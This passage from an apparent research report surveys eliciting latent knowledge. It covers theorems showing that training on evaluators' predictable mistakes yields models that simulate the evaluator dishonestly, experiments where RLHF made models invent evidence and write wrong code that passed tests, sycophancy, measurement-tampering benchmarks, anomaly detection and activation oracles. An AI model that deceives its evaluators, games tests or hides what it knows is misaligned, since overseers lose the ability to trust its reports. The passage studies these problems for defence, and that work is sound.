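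Random mistakes are less harmful. If the 180 wrong labels were scattered over all 10,000 programs, and nothing about a program showed whether its reviewer had made a mistake, the best prediction of each label would be the right answer. The human simulator would have no predictable mistakes to copy, and both reporters would disagree with the 180 wrong labels.

Predictable mistakes can also be harmless if they are rare enough and the reporter gives only a plain answer. If reviewers missed the fault in 60 of the 200 programs, "unsafe" would still match most of the labels. But this protection disappears if training scores probabilities. Under the usual logarithmic loss, an honest reporter that is 99% sure of the fault has an average loss on these programs of

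$$-0.7\ln 0.99-0.3\ln 0.01\approx 1.39$$

while one that predicts the reviewers' 70–30 split has a loss of

$$-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3\approx 0.61$$

One predictable error in real training data is a preference for agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that optimizing for such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

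Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic that training can tolerate a few label errors if something else about it favours the honest reporter. For example, if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn its task, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable. To keep errors this rare, they suggest that developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is better. Developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong, so that the person can withhold the label. Or they could find the few examples that most strongly push the reporter towards imitating people, and relabel them more carefully.

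Penalizing only confident corrections would remove a lot of noise, but it would leave the reviewers' mistakes about the timing fault if they feel sure the programs are safe. Relabelling helps if the person doing it can find the fault. The critic seems most useful, since it might tell reviewers about timing faults in general. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and human judgements. But the critic still has to report what it knows, and getting it to do so is a smaller version of the original problem.

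### What Friedl and colleagues proved

Friedl and colleagues turn the argument about label errors into a theorem. In their setting, an evaluator judges each answer, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They call an agent robustly capable if it gets the highest reward it can expect in every situation under consideration. The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, for some question in training,

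$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid x)\neq \arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the agent observes, $Y$ is the truth and $E$ is the evaluator's verdict. In the timing-fault example, the most probable truth is "unsafe" and the most probable verdict is "safe".

The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. In the proof, matching the evaluator's verdict of "safe" earns the most reward, so a capable agent gives that answer. An earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment must have learned how the environment works. The agent therefore knows that the program is probably unsafe, so its answer is dishonest rather than just wrong.

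A real model may not be fully capable, and this can keep it from copying every error in its labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* notes that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of the weaker model's errors. The proof also covers only the situations in training. A model could learn to copy one common mistake and still report its own belief on other subjects, although the reward would not encourage this.

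Correct labels do not guarantee honesty either, as the SmartVault example showed. In Friedl and colleagues' version, an engineer accurately labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the model later receives code with failures too subtle for the engineer to detect. A model that predicts correctness and one that predicts the engineer's opinion both match the training labels perfectly, but they give different answers on the new code.

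Their impossibility theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The second assumption makes this conclusion less surprising than the word "impossibility" suggests. But the theorem also proves that the simulator is among the fully capable agents, so no test of performance on the training situations can exclude it. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the simulator.

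Both theorems describe a simplified world:

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The agent and the world have the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them. | Differences between the model's concepts and ours |
| The agent is right about what it observes and makes the best use of its model of the world. | Misperception and limited computing power |
| The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. | Evaluators with mistaken theories |
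| An answer is a single best guess about one variable. | Stated probabilities and questions about causes |

The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, and that the best way to answer changes with the circumstances. It holds for almost all environments that meet these assumptions.

Some of these assumptions make honesty easier to achieve, so the training method would probably still fail without them. For instance, if the evaluator had a mistaken theory, the model would have more errors to learn. The effect of limited computing power is harder to judge, because either honest answers or imitation could require too much computation.

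The impossibility theorem does not cover methods that reliably prefer honest agents for some other reason, such as a well-chosen penalty on computation, or feedback based on a model's internals. Because the theorem assumes indifference, it does not establish the broader claim in Friedl and colleagues' abstract that no training based only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. A method that uses only behaviour might still favour honesty through its inductive bias, though nobody has shown that any current method does.

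Better incentives don't fully solve the problem. Economists have devised payments under which a forecaster does best by stating their real probabilities, but these payments depend on what actually happened, which developers often can't find out. A forecaster also gets paid for each forecast, whereas a language model usually gets no reward for its answers after training. Training therefore has to make the model answer honestly even without one.

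### Models that became more convincing

In the 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues, training made models better at convincing people but hardly any better at the tasks. The team used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so the team used automatic substitutes. For the reading task, these were models trained on human judgements. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

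Afterwards, 35 people recruited mainly online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
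| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests evaluators wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but people could easily spot its failure.

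Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the reading results in a later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the stories short during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

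They then repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original effect. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other two rewards.

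Another version of the review, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but most readers would not have understood a standard training setup to mean this. The reviewers also found shortened inputs in about a third of cases in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there.

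A model that never saw the relevant part of a story has no knowledge to withhold. The reading results therefore show that training can reward persuasion, but not that training turned an honest model into one that simulates its evaluators. The programming task is closer to the theorem about learnable mistakes, because a reward based on two simple tests makes errors that a model can predict. But nobody showed that the model knew its programs were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected planted faults in another model's code almost perfectly, and on these programs it did little better than guessing. The model may not have known about the faults, or the probe may have missed what the model knew.

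### Telling the model who is judging

If a model is going to learn how its judges behave, developers could tell it which judge is evaluating it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the judge to every training prompt, including, for example, how biased or easily persuaded the judge is. After training, the developers describe an ideal judge instead. They hope the model will attribute the errors in its training to the flawed judges and avoid those errors when the prompt describes a judge without those flaws.

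The first of two small experiments used political writing. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that were each written from one of four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the viewpoint. At test time, the prompts replaced the viewpoint with "UNBIASED", a label that had not appeared in training. Another AI model then graded whether the answers to paired questions from opposite sides were even-handed.

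The second experiment tested whether a model would agree with a user's wrong arithmetic. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether it was correct. The basic reward depended on the judge's suggestibility $s$:

| User's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
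| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave its value. At test time, the prompt described a judge with a suggestibility of zero. In both experiments, the researchers compared this method with training without labels and training with randomly shuffled labels.

| Measure | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
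| Even-handed political answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on addition | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |
| False-positive rate on addition | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |

Correct labels clearly helped in both experiments. The political model was still less even-handed than it had been before training on biased answers, although it refused to answer far less often. The method worked well on addition in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

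The addition experiment is an easier test than it may seem. For a judge with a suggestibility $s$ of 0.6, rejecting a wrong answer earns a reward of 1 and accepting it earns 0.6, so training already favours the truth. The same holds for every judge with $s$ below 1. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, about half of the training would have rewarded truthful answers, and the labels identified which half. Without labels, accepting a wrong answer would earn 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so training would have done little to change the model's answers. The model with labels only had to extend a rule it had learned for fairly strict judges to a slightly stricter one.

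Eliciting latent knowledge requires the model to generalize further, because every available judge may miss a certain flaw and the model has to work out that an ideal judge would notice it. The models in these experiments could presumably already add small numbers and write balanced answers, and people can check both. The results show that a description of the judge can reduce the influence of known biases, but not whether the model would report something that none of its judges could have noticed.

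### Treating statements as evidence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a more radical change. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is designed to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Because people sometimes write things that are false, the system treats their statements as evidence about the facts rather than as examples of correct answers.

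*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training data should mark this difference. If a reviewer writes that a program is safe, the dataset records that the reviewer wrote this, along with the date and source. The record stays true even if the program is unsafe. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. Under this rule, the old belief about the best way to place points in a plane would have entered the data as something mathematicians said, so the system would not have had to treat it as true.

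The system must include the truth of each recorded claim among the possible explanations of why someone made it. Training adjusts the probabilities of these explanations to fit all the records. Users can then ask whether a claim is true instead of asking what a person would say.

A small example shows how the two answers come apart. Suppose 70% of programs are safe. Reviewers approve 95% of safe programs but also 60% of unsafe ones. After one approval, the probability that the program is safe is

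$$\frac{0.7\times0.95}{0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.79$$

If reviewers judge independently, the probability that a second one would also approve is

$$0.79\times0.95+0.21\times0.6\approx0.88$$

Now suppose the data include a log of a crash that only an unsafe program could have caused. The probability that the program is safe falls to zero, but a reviewer who has not seen the log would still approve it 60% of the time.

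This design deals well with the problem described by the theorem about learnable mistakes, because the reviewer's error no longer acts as a wrong label. The system can predict the error without repeating it. This depends on sorting the data correctly, since an error recorded as a plain fact would again be a wrong label. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting has to achieve but do not give a finished procedure.

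The ambiguity in the impossibility theorem is harder to remove, and Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. The system needs a variable for "the program is safe", and it might also have one for "reviewers generally think the program is safe". Either can help explain why reviewers approve the program. If the reviewers share a blind spot, their general opinion may explain the approvals better than the program's actual safety does. The system could therefore use the words "the program is safe" for the reviewers' opinion instead of the fact.

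Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favour the fact over the opinion because the fact explains more. A real flaw can account for crash logs, repairs and complaints as well as what reviewers write, while an opinion mainly accounts for the writing. They also expect the system to learn from measurements and proofs what plain factual statements mean, and to apply this to subjects where it has seen only people's claims. This is plausible for software, where there is plenty of evidence besides opinions, but less convincing for subjects where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. Bengio and colleagues present both expectations as assumptions that need testing.

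The design also requires the system to state in words the explanations it relies on and give each a probability, so people can inspect them. This could expose some hidden beliefs, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold others it cannot express this way, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution. It bounds the chance that training produces a system whose errors fit together to cause serious harm, and it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. Such a guarantee would be valuable even if some answers still reflected human opinion.

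### Whether an ideal judge's view is the model's own

Evaluation-conditioned training asks for the answer that would satisfy an ideal judge, while Scientist AI asks for the fact. These may amount to the same thing, depending on what "ideal" means. For a judge who is never wrong, the verdict $B_h$ always equals the truth $Y$, so

$$P(B_h=y\mid x)=P(Y=y\mid x)$$

for every answer $y$. As Friedl and colleagues note, the best guess about an infallible evaluator's verdict is then also the best guess about the truth. The model may reach the answer by a different route, but for someone who only needs the answer this makes no difference.

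Training on the judgements of an excellent but imperfect judge does not give the same guarantee. In the museum example, the model can tell from a wall sensor that the painting is a forgery.

| Judge whose verdict the model predicts | Predicted verdict | Same as the model's belief? |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff | Original | No |
| An expert with a month to study the painting but no sensor data | Original | No |
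| The same expert, with the sensor data and an explanation of it | Forgery | Yes |
| A judge who is never wrong | Forgery | Yes |

The expert in the second row may be unbiased and reason perfectly, so a model told to answer as an unbiased, careful judge could still give the wrong answer.

The two can differ even when the judge knows more than the model. Suppose the model thinks a program has a 55% chance of being safe, so its own best guess is "safe". An expert will run a further test. The model expects a 40% chance that the test will prove the program safe, and a 60% chance that it will leave the expert only 25% confident. These figures are consistent, because

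$$0.4\times1+0.6\times0.25=0.55$$

But the expert's most likely verdict is "unsafe". A model that predicts this verdict would give the opposite of its own best guess, even though it expects the expert to be better informed. The conflict disappears if the model instead reports the average probability of "safe" it expects the expert to assign, which is 55%.

Developers can try to avoid these problems by describing a judge who knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake. But they have no verdicts from such a judge on questions that people can't answer, so they can't train the model on them or check its predictions against them. A model that has learned about judges from human writing may instead predict the verdict of an expert whom people consider ideal. In the museum, that could be a famous conservator who examines the paint carefully and never asks about the sensor on the wall.

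## Inspecting how an answer is computed

Only a human simulator's answer passes through a representation of what a person would think, so looking inside the network might distinguish it from a direct translator even when both give the same answer. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out.

One way to look is to change the network's activations while it computes an answer. Assume that researchers have found where the network represents the diamond's location and where it represents the opinion of a person watching the camera. They start from a case in which the diamond is safe and looks safe, then overwrite one representation while holding the other fixed:

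| Change inside the network | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | Safe |
| The diamond's location becomes "stolen" | Stolen | Safe |
| The person's opinion becomes "stolen" | Safe | Stolen |

Holding the other representation fixed matters because a stolen diamond would normally change the predicted footage, and then both answers would change. Steele and colleagues did something similar with Anna's cup, but their texts stated both colours, so the researchers knew what to look for.

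An honest answer can also depend on human opinion. If a model's only evidence about a battle is what historians wrote, changing its representation of their opinion should change its own belief. It is a bad sign if an answer follows human opinion even when the model has evidence that people are wrong, as in the example of the sensor behind the forged painting.

### Classifiers that behave identically

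In 2024, Samuel Marks described a simpler version of the problem. Two classifiers give the same output on every input in some restricted set $A$:

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in A$$

Suppose two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, agree on a set of inputs $A$, but only one does the intended task. Researchers have to work out which will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs, using labels only from $A$. In a harder version, they don't see any inputs from outside $A$. One of Marks's examples is the problem this report covers. In it, $C_1$ gives the best guess of a smart human, $C_2$ gives the best guess of a model smarter than any human, and $A$ contains statements that people reliably judge correctly.

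Marks and his coauthors solved a much easier case. They wanted a classifier that could tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse, but all the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, its output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time.

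To correct this without using the balanced set, they trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They picked the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the original biographies, then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features to be about gender, including one active on women's names and one that promoted words such as "himself" and "beard". Setting these 55 to zero raised the accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the linear classifier on the same one-sided biographies raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

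This shows that inspection can correct a classifier without labels from the cases where the two tasks differ. But inspection worked here because anyone can see that a woman's name is irrelevant to whether she is a nurse.

### Recognizing a feature for what people think

Marks expects the same procedure to fail completely at separating truth from human belief. Suppose a network has one feature for "true" and another for "true according to experts". A reviewer who looks at the statements that activate each feature would see nearly the same list for both. But if a program has a flaw that nobody has noticed, for example, the statement "this program is safe" activates the expert-belief feature and not the truth feature. The reviewer, who also thinks the program is safe, would conclude that the truth feature was wrong and might remove it instead of the expert-belief feature.

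Statements of common misconceptions could reveal a feature for popular belief, but not one for informed opinion.

Marks suggests working out what a feature does from how it interacts with other features. For example, a feature for what people think might depend on who is watching and what they can see, and might affect predictions of what they will say. A reviewer could check these connections without knowing whether the program is safe. Marks and his coauthors automatically catalogued thousands of groups of interacting features, but had no good way to judge the quality of the results. Removing a feature may not remove the information it carries, because the network may also carry that information in a form that the autoencoder missed. Removing everything about human opinion would also remove evidence that the model needs.

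Tampering should be easier to spot than human belief in general. A classifier that detects whether the camera shows a diamond must depend on the camera for every input, so researchers could look for features that represent cameras.

### Flagging an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. The method starts from trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, and explains from the network's weights and inputs why the network predicts this appearance. When the network predicts the same appearance in a new case, the method checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. This would not require anyone to recognize individual features.

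In the trusted cases, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that persists over time. If a robber puts a picture in front of the camera, the predicted image is the same, but the light no longer comes from those atoms, so the explanation fails and the method flags the case. It should also flag a robber who swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, because the arrangement is the same only because someone rebuilt it.

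The explanation has to cover the prediction behind the answer as well as the answer itself. In a tampered case, a human simulator answers "safe" for its usual reason, that a person would think so, and explaining only that step would reveal nothing unusual. ARC therefore asks why the predictor expects to see a diamond on camera.

ARC also suggested practice problems with language models. In one, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written this because it doesn't know the answer, or because it thinks the character doesn't. A method that could tell these apart would separate the model's own belief from its prediction of someone else's.

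A large trusted set may contain a little unnoticed tampering, so the explanation may include tampering as one of its reasons. ARC's remedy is to assume the worst. Let $p_k$ be the share of trusted cases in which reason $k$ makes the diamond look safe, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the share due to tampering. A set $S$ of reasons could then contain all the good ones if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \geq (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

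The method flags a new case if any such set fails to explain it. Here is an invented example with $\varepsilon = 1\%$:

| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | Could $S$ leave it out? | New case with this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Accepted |
| An ordinary lock stops the robber | 9.2% | No | Accepted |
| Someone has tampered with the camera | 0.5% | Yes | Flagged |
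| A rare defence stops the robber | 0.3% | Yes | Flagged |

The last row is a false alarm. ARC considered this kind manageable, but worried more about defences that never occur in the trusted cases. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, the method might flag a clever new defence just as it flags tampering. An AI system that is useful because it finds new solutions would often trigger these false alarms.

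A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. When a new defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there, but when a robber fools both sensors, the readings are normal because of the robber's plan. ARC hoped to identify the common cause of the two readings and accept a new defence only if that cause was the diamond's presence. It set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

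ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether the conceptual difference between tampering and the normal reason is enough to tell them apart. A test for prime numbers gives some reason to doubt that it is. If $n$ is prime, then $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, for every whole number $a$. The number 563 passes this test because it is prime, but 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17, passes because of a coincidence involving its factors. The reasons are very different, yet the steps of the test look the same for both numbers. If a network's computation were like this, finding the reason for its result could take much more work than the computation itself.

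In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. This could matter for rare failures. If a network tampers in one case in a million, a thousand random trials will probably miss it, but an estimate based on the weights might not. A 2026 account, which an ARC researcher wrote in a personal capacity, reports an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of a simple layered network, averaged over possible settings of its weights. Training gives real networks structure that such estimates have to take into account, and ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

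The account lists anomaly detection, which was mostly on hold by then, as an optional part of the plan. It also describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. ARC's tools might be able to train a model to do either, but the author thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what to train for.

### Tests with tampered measurements

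Researchers have tried simpler methods that don't need a theory of explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all look good even though the outcome is bad. Each dataset has a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they may be wrong and the methods aren't given the correct answers. A method's score is how often it ranks a real success above a fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

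| Question | Measurements | How they can all be wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program leave the diamond in the vault? | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | The program adds decoys or alters the measuring functions | Up to 0.93 with a small code model |
| Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Bank website, phone call to the bank, list of transactions | The AI deceives the auditor | Better than simple methods, far from perfect |
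| Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of a rewritten version | Other conditions lead to similar changes | Better than simple methods, below a probe with correct labels |
| Is a function correct? | Test results | A wrong function passes every test | No better than simple methods |

The most successful method relies on the idea that failed tampering leaves traces. If someone hacks one of two cameras, their footage will disagree. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, and used the probe to look for tampering where all the measurements agreed. The probe reached 0.93 on the vault programs. They also set a threshold meant to let through 5% of the fakes, and it let through 3.8%.

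Roger and colleagues report in one place that four methods came close to a probe trained with correct labels, and in another that none did, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement was left. There is also some doubt about what the probes detected. Replacing the keywords and symbols in the programs with arbitrary letters barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated data rather than their knowledge of code.

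The researchers trained models on measurements because they did not expect asking a model directly to work in the hard cases. No pre-training text pairs the question "is there a diamond?" with an answer that required superhuman understanding, so a model would probably answer with what humans think. Training on measurements depends less on human writing. But a flaw that everyone has overlooked involves no tampering, and it may leave no conflicting measurements for a probe to learn from. The datasets were also fixed, so nothing in them was trying to evade detection.

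EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tested anomaly detection on models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. A simple method distinguished the two ways of answering with an average score of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned the difference strongly. The names may have made this easier, and there is no such obvious marker when a real model relies on human opinion. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports wider tests from 2025, in which detectors did well on some tasks but none did well on all of them.

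### Asking another model about the activations

A more recent approach is to ask about a model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to do this. The prompt for such an oracle contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

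$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle then answers the question. It learned from about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it predicted the text just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. In another 336,000, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive or whether a statement was true. The rest were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received.

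The oracles could find some information that models did not reveal. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but were trained never to say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. When a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle stated it correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from any of these models.

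These results show that an oracle can report information the model doesn't state, but not whose view it reports when asked whether something is true. Like the reporter in the SmartVault, the oracle learned what "Is this statement true?" means from statements that people had already labelled. So when asked whether a program is safe, it could report either the model's own belief or the model's prediction of what informed people would believe. The secret-word tests don't settle which, because the researchers knew the words and could check the answers. Questions about common misconceptions wouldn't settle it either, since they could show only whether the oracle follows popular belief.

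Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles also often guess, because nothing in their training taught them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone. An oracle that did this with a program would be giving its own opinion of the code rather than the model's. An oracle's failure to mention a concept also doesn't show that the model lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can be unable to detect a concept that is present in the activations.

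An oracle gives an answer without showing how it was computed. To find out whether the oracle reads the model's belief or the model's prediction of human belief, researchers could change one of the two in the activations and see whether the oracle's answer changes. They would first have to find both representations without the oracle's help.

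## Whether the problem grows with capability

Most experiments have used questions that people could answer and models that knew little beyond what their overseers knew. A method that works under those conditions might fail on a more capable model, or it might work better. There are four main reasons to expect that a model's own belief and its prediction of human belief will become harder to separate as capability grows, and each rests on a different assumption.

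### Reasons to expect growth

A more capable model is right about more questions that people get wrong, but this makes the problem grow only if the model makes discoveries faster than people learn of them. For example, once the maintainers of OpenBSD had patched the flaw that Mythos Preview found, an informed person and the model agreed about it again. The backlog of unreviewed reports suggests that people aren't keeping up, at least in software.

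The more a model's own knowledge differs from its prediction of human belief, the more it matters which one we find, but the two features should also be easier to tell apart. Burns's search for a second feature penalizes the squared correlation between the two sets of answers. If the model's own answers match its predictions of people's answers on 98% of balanced yes-or-no questions, the correlation is 0.96 and its square is 0.92. If they match on 80%, the correlation is 0.6 and its square is 0.36, so the penalty pushes the search away from the right feature much less.

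A more capable model also predicts people better, including their mistakes. This matters most when training uses labels that people got wrong. In the earlier example, reviewers mislabelled 180 of 10,000 programs. A model that knows the right answers can match those labels only as well as it can predict the mistakes:

| Reporter | Mistakes it predicts | Correct labels it takes for mistakes | Labels it fails to match |
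|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Imitator with a poor model of reviewers | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| Imitator with a good model of reviewers | 170 | 20 | 30 |

The model that imitates reviewers poorly would have done better by answering honestly. With these invented numbers, imitation beats honesty only when the model understands reviewers well enough, so the same labels could be harmless for one model and harmful for its successor. This requires human mistakes to be predictable. The model must also know more than the reviewers, since otherwise it would have no extra knowledge to hide by imitating them.

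People may also be able to check a smaller share of what AI systems do. In the SmartVault, the human simulator starts to give wrong answers once the plans are too sophisticated for people to follow. This assumes that the work becomes harder to check faster than people get better at checking it. Developers could keep adding sensors, but Christiano and colleagues think it unnecessarily dangerous to rely on that to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Developers could also refuse to use systems whose plans nobody understands, but if such plans work well, someone will have a strong incentive to use them anyway. Reading models' written reasoning may not solve the problem either, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

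Finally, a larger model's concepts may be further from ours, which would make honest translation harder. This matters only if the concepts differ on the questions overseers ask. A model could represent protein chemistry in a way no chemist would recognize and still represent "someone has covered the camera" much as we do. Training mainly on human writing favors keeping human concepts, because predicting the text requires them. This effect is weaker for a model that learns a lot by trial and error.

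### What the models of 2022 may have represented

Burns had a good argument that the success of a label-free method such as CCS would carry over to better models. Training on human feedback changes fundamentally when people can no longer judge the answers, but CCS runs the same way whether or not anyone knows the answer. Its accuracy on questions people can answer is therefore some evidence of its accuracy on questions they can't.

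But he suspected that the models themselves would change. He guessed in 2022 that language models represented, very roughly, what a human would say is true, and had no other truth-like feature. A superhuman model might also have a feature for what the model itself takes to be true. If he was right, CCS did well in 2022 partly because there was only one such feature to find, and its accuracy on those models would be little evidence of which feature it would find in a model with both.

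Christiano, commenting soon after Burns's proposal appeared, also thought people should be careful about interpreting the result. A model is likely to have a clean internal representation of something close to the answer it is about to give, so he was not surprised that a probe could match zero-shot prompting. He was more interested in how far a probe could outperform prompting. Burns agreed that such a representation was likely, but he would have expected researchers to need labels to find it.

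Later experiments are some evidence against Burns's suspicion. Mallen and colleagues tested models with at most 12 billion parameters and found that they represented the correct answers as well as Bob's wrong ones. So even small models can represent something other than the answer they are about to give. But informed people also accept those correct answers, so the models may have represented what a careful human would say.

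One reader of the proposal doubted that pre-training would ever push a model to represent the truth itself. If knowing the truth doesn't improve its predictions of text, the model may represent only what is consistent with the worldview of the most reliable authors. A probe for that feature could be very useful because it could predict what those authors would say about a question they had never considered, but it would also repeat any mistake they all made. Burns thought this view was probably right by default in many settings, but not all.

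### Why a superhuman model might represent the truth

Burns's main exception is a thought experiment in which a prompt contains very hard questions that the model can answer and no human can, each followed by the correct answer. He predicted that a good enough model would answer a new question of the same kind correctly, because a text that has been right so far will probably stay right. To do this, the model has to track whether the answers are true, much as it tracks whether a film reviewer sounds pleased in order to predict the rest of the review.

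We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose the model initially gives odds of one to a million that the writer reliably knows such things, and otherwise expects guesses that are right half the time. Each correct answer to a yes-or-no question doubles the odds, so after $n$ of them they are

$$\frac{2^n}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

After 20 correct answers the odds are about even, and after 24 they are about 17 to one. From then on, the model's own belief is the best predictor of the next word, much better than what an ordinary person would say.

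The calculation works only if the model already has the answers, because otherwise it could not detect that the writer was right. The model must also assign some probability to such a writer, although its training text contains few or none. The argument also assumes an unusual prompt. Given a plain question, the model might predict what an ordinary writer would say.

Burns hypothesized that a superhuman model would either represent the truth by default or that researchers could easily get it to by changing the prompt or the training. For instance, a prompt might suggest that the text's author could be both truthful and superhuman, so that working out what such an author would say would help the model predict the text. Burns also thought it much easier to make a model consider whether a statement is true than to make it say whether it is true, and a probe only needs the model to consider it.

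He was less sure that a model would connect its knowledge to language. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has superhuman concepts that it cannot put into words. A language model might likewise use what it knows to make a plan without ever computing whether an English sentence about the plan is true. A probe that compares "Yes" and "No" after such a sentence could then find only the human view, because the model would have connected only that view to the sentence.

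This difficulty concerned Christiano most, particularly once training no longer ties a model's beliefs to what people write. He wanted label-free methods tested on Go-playing programs, which are not trained on text. Burns replied that he was already working on something similar.

### Reporting the truth or saying what scores well

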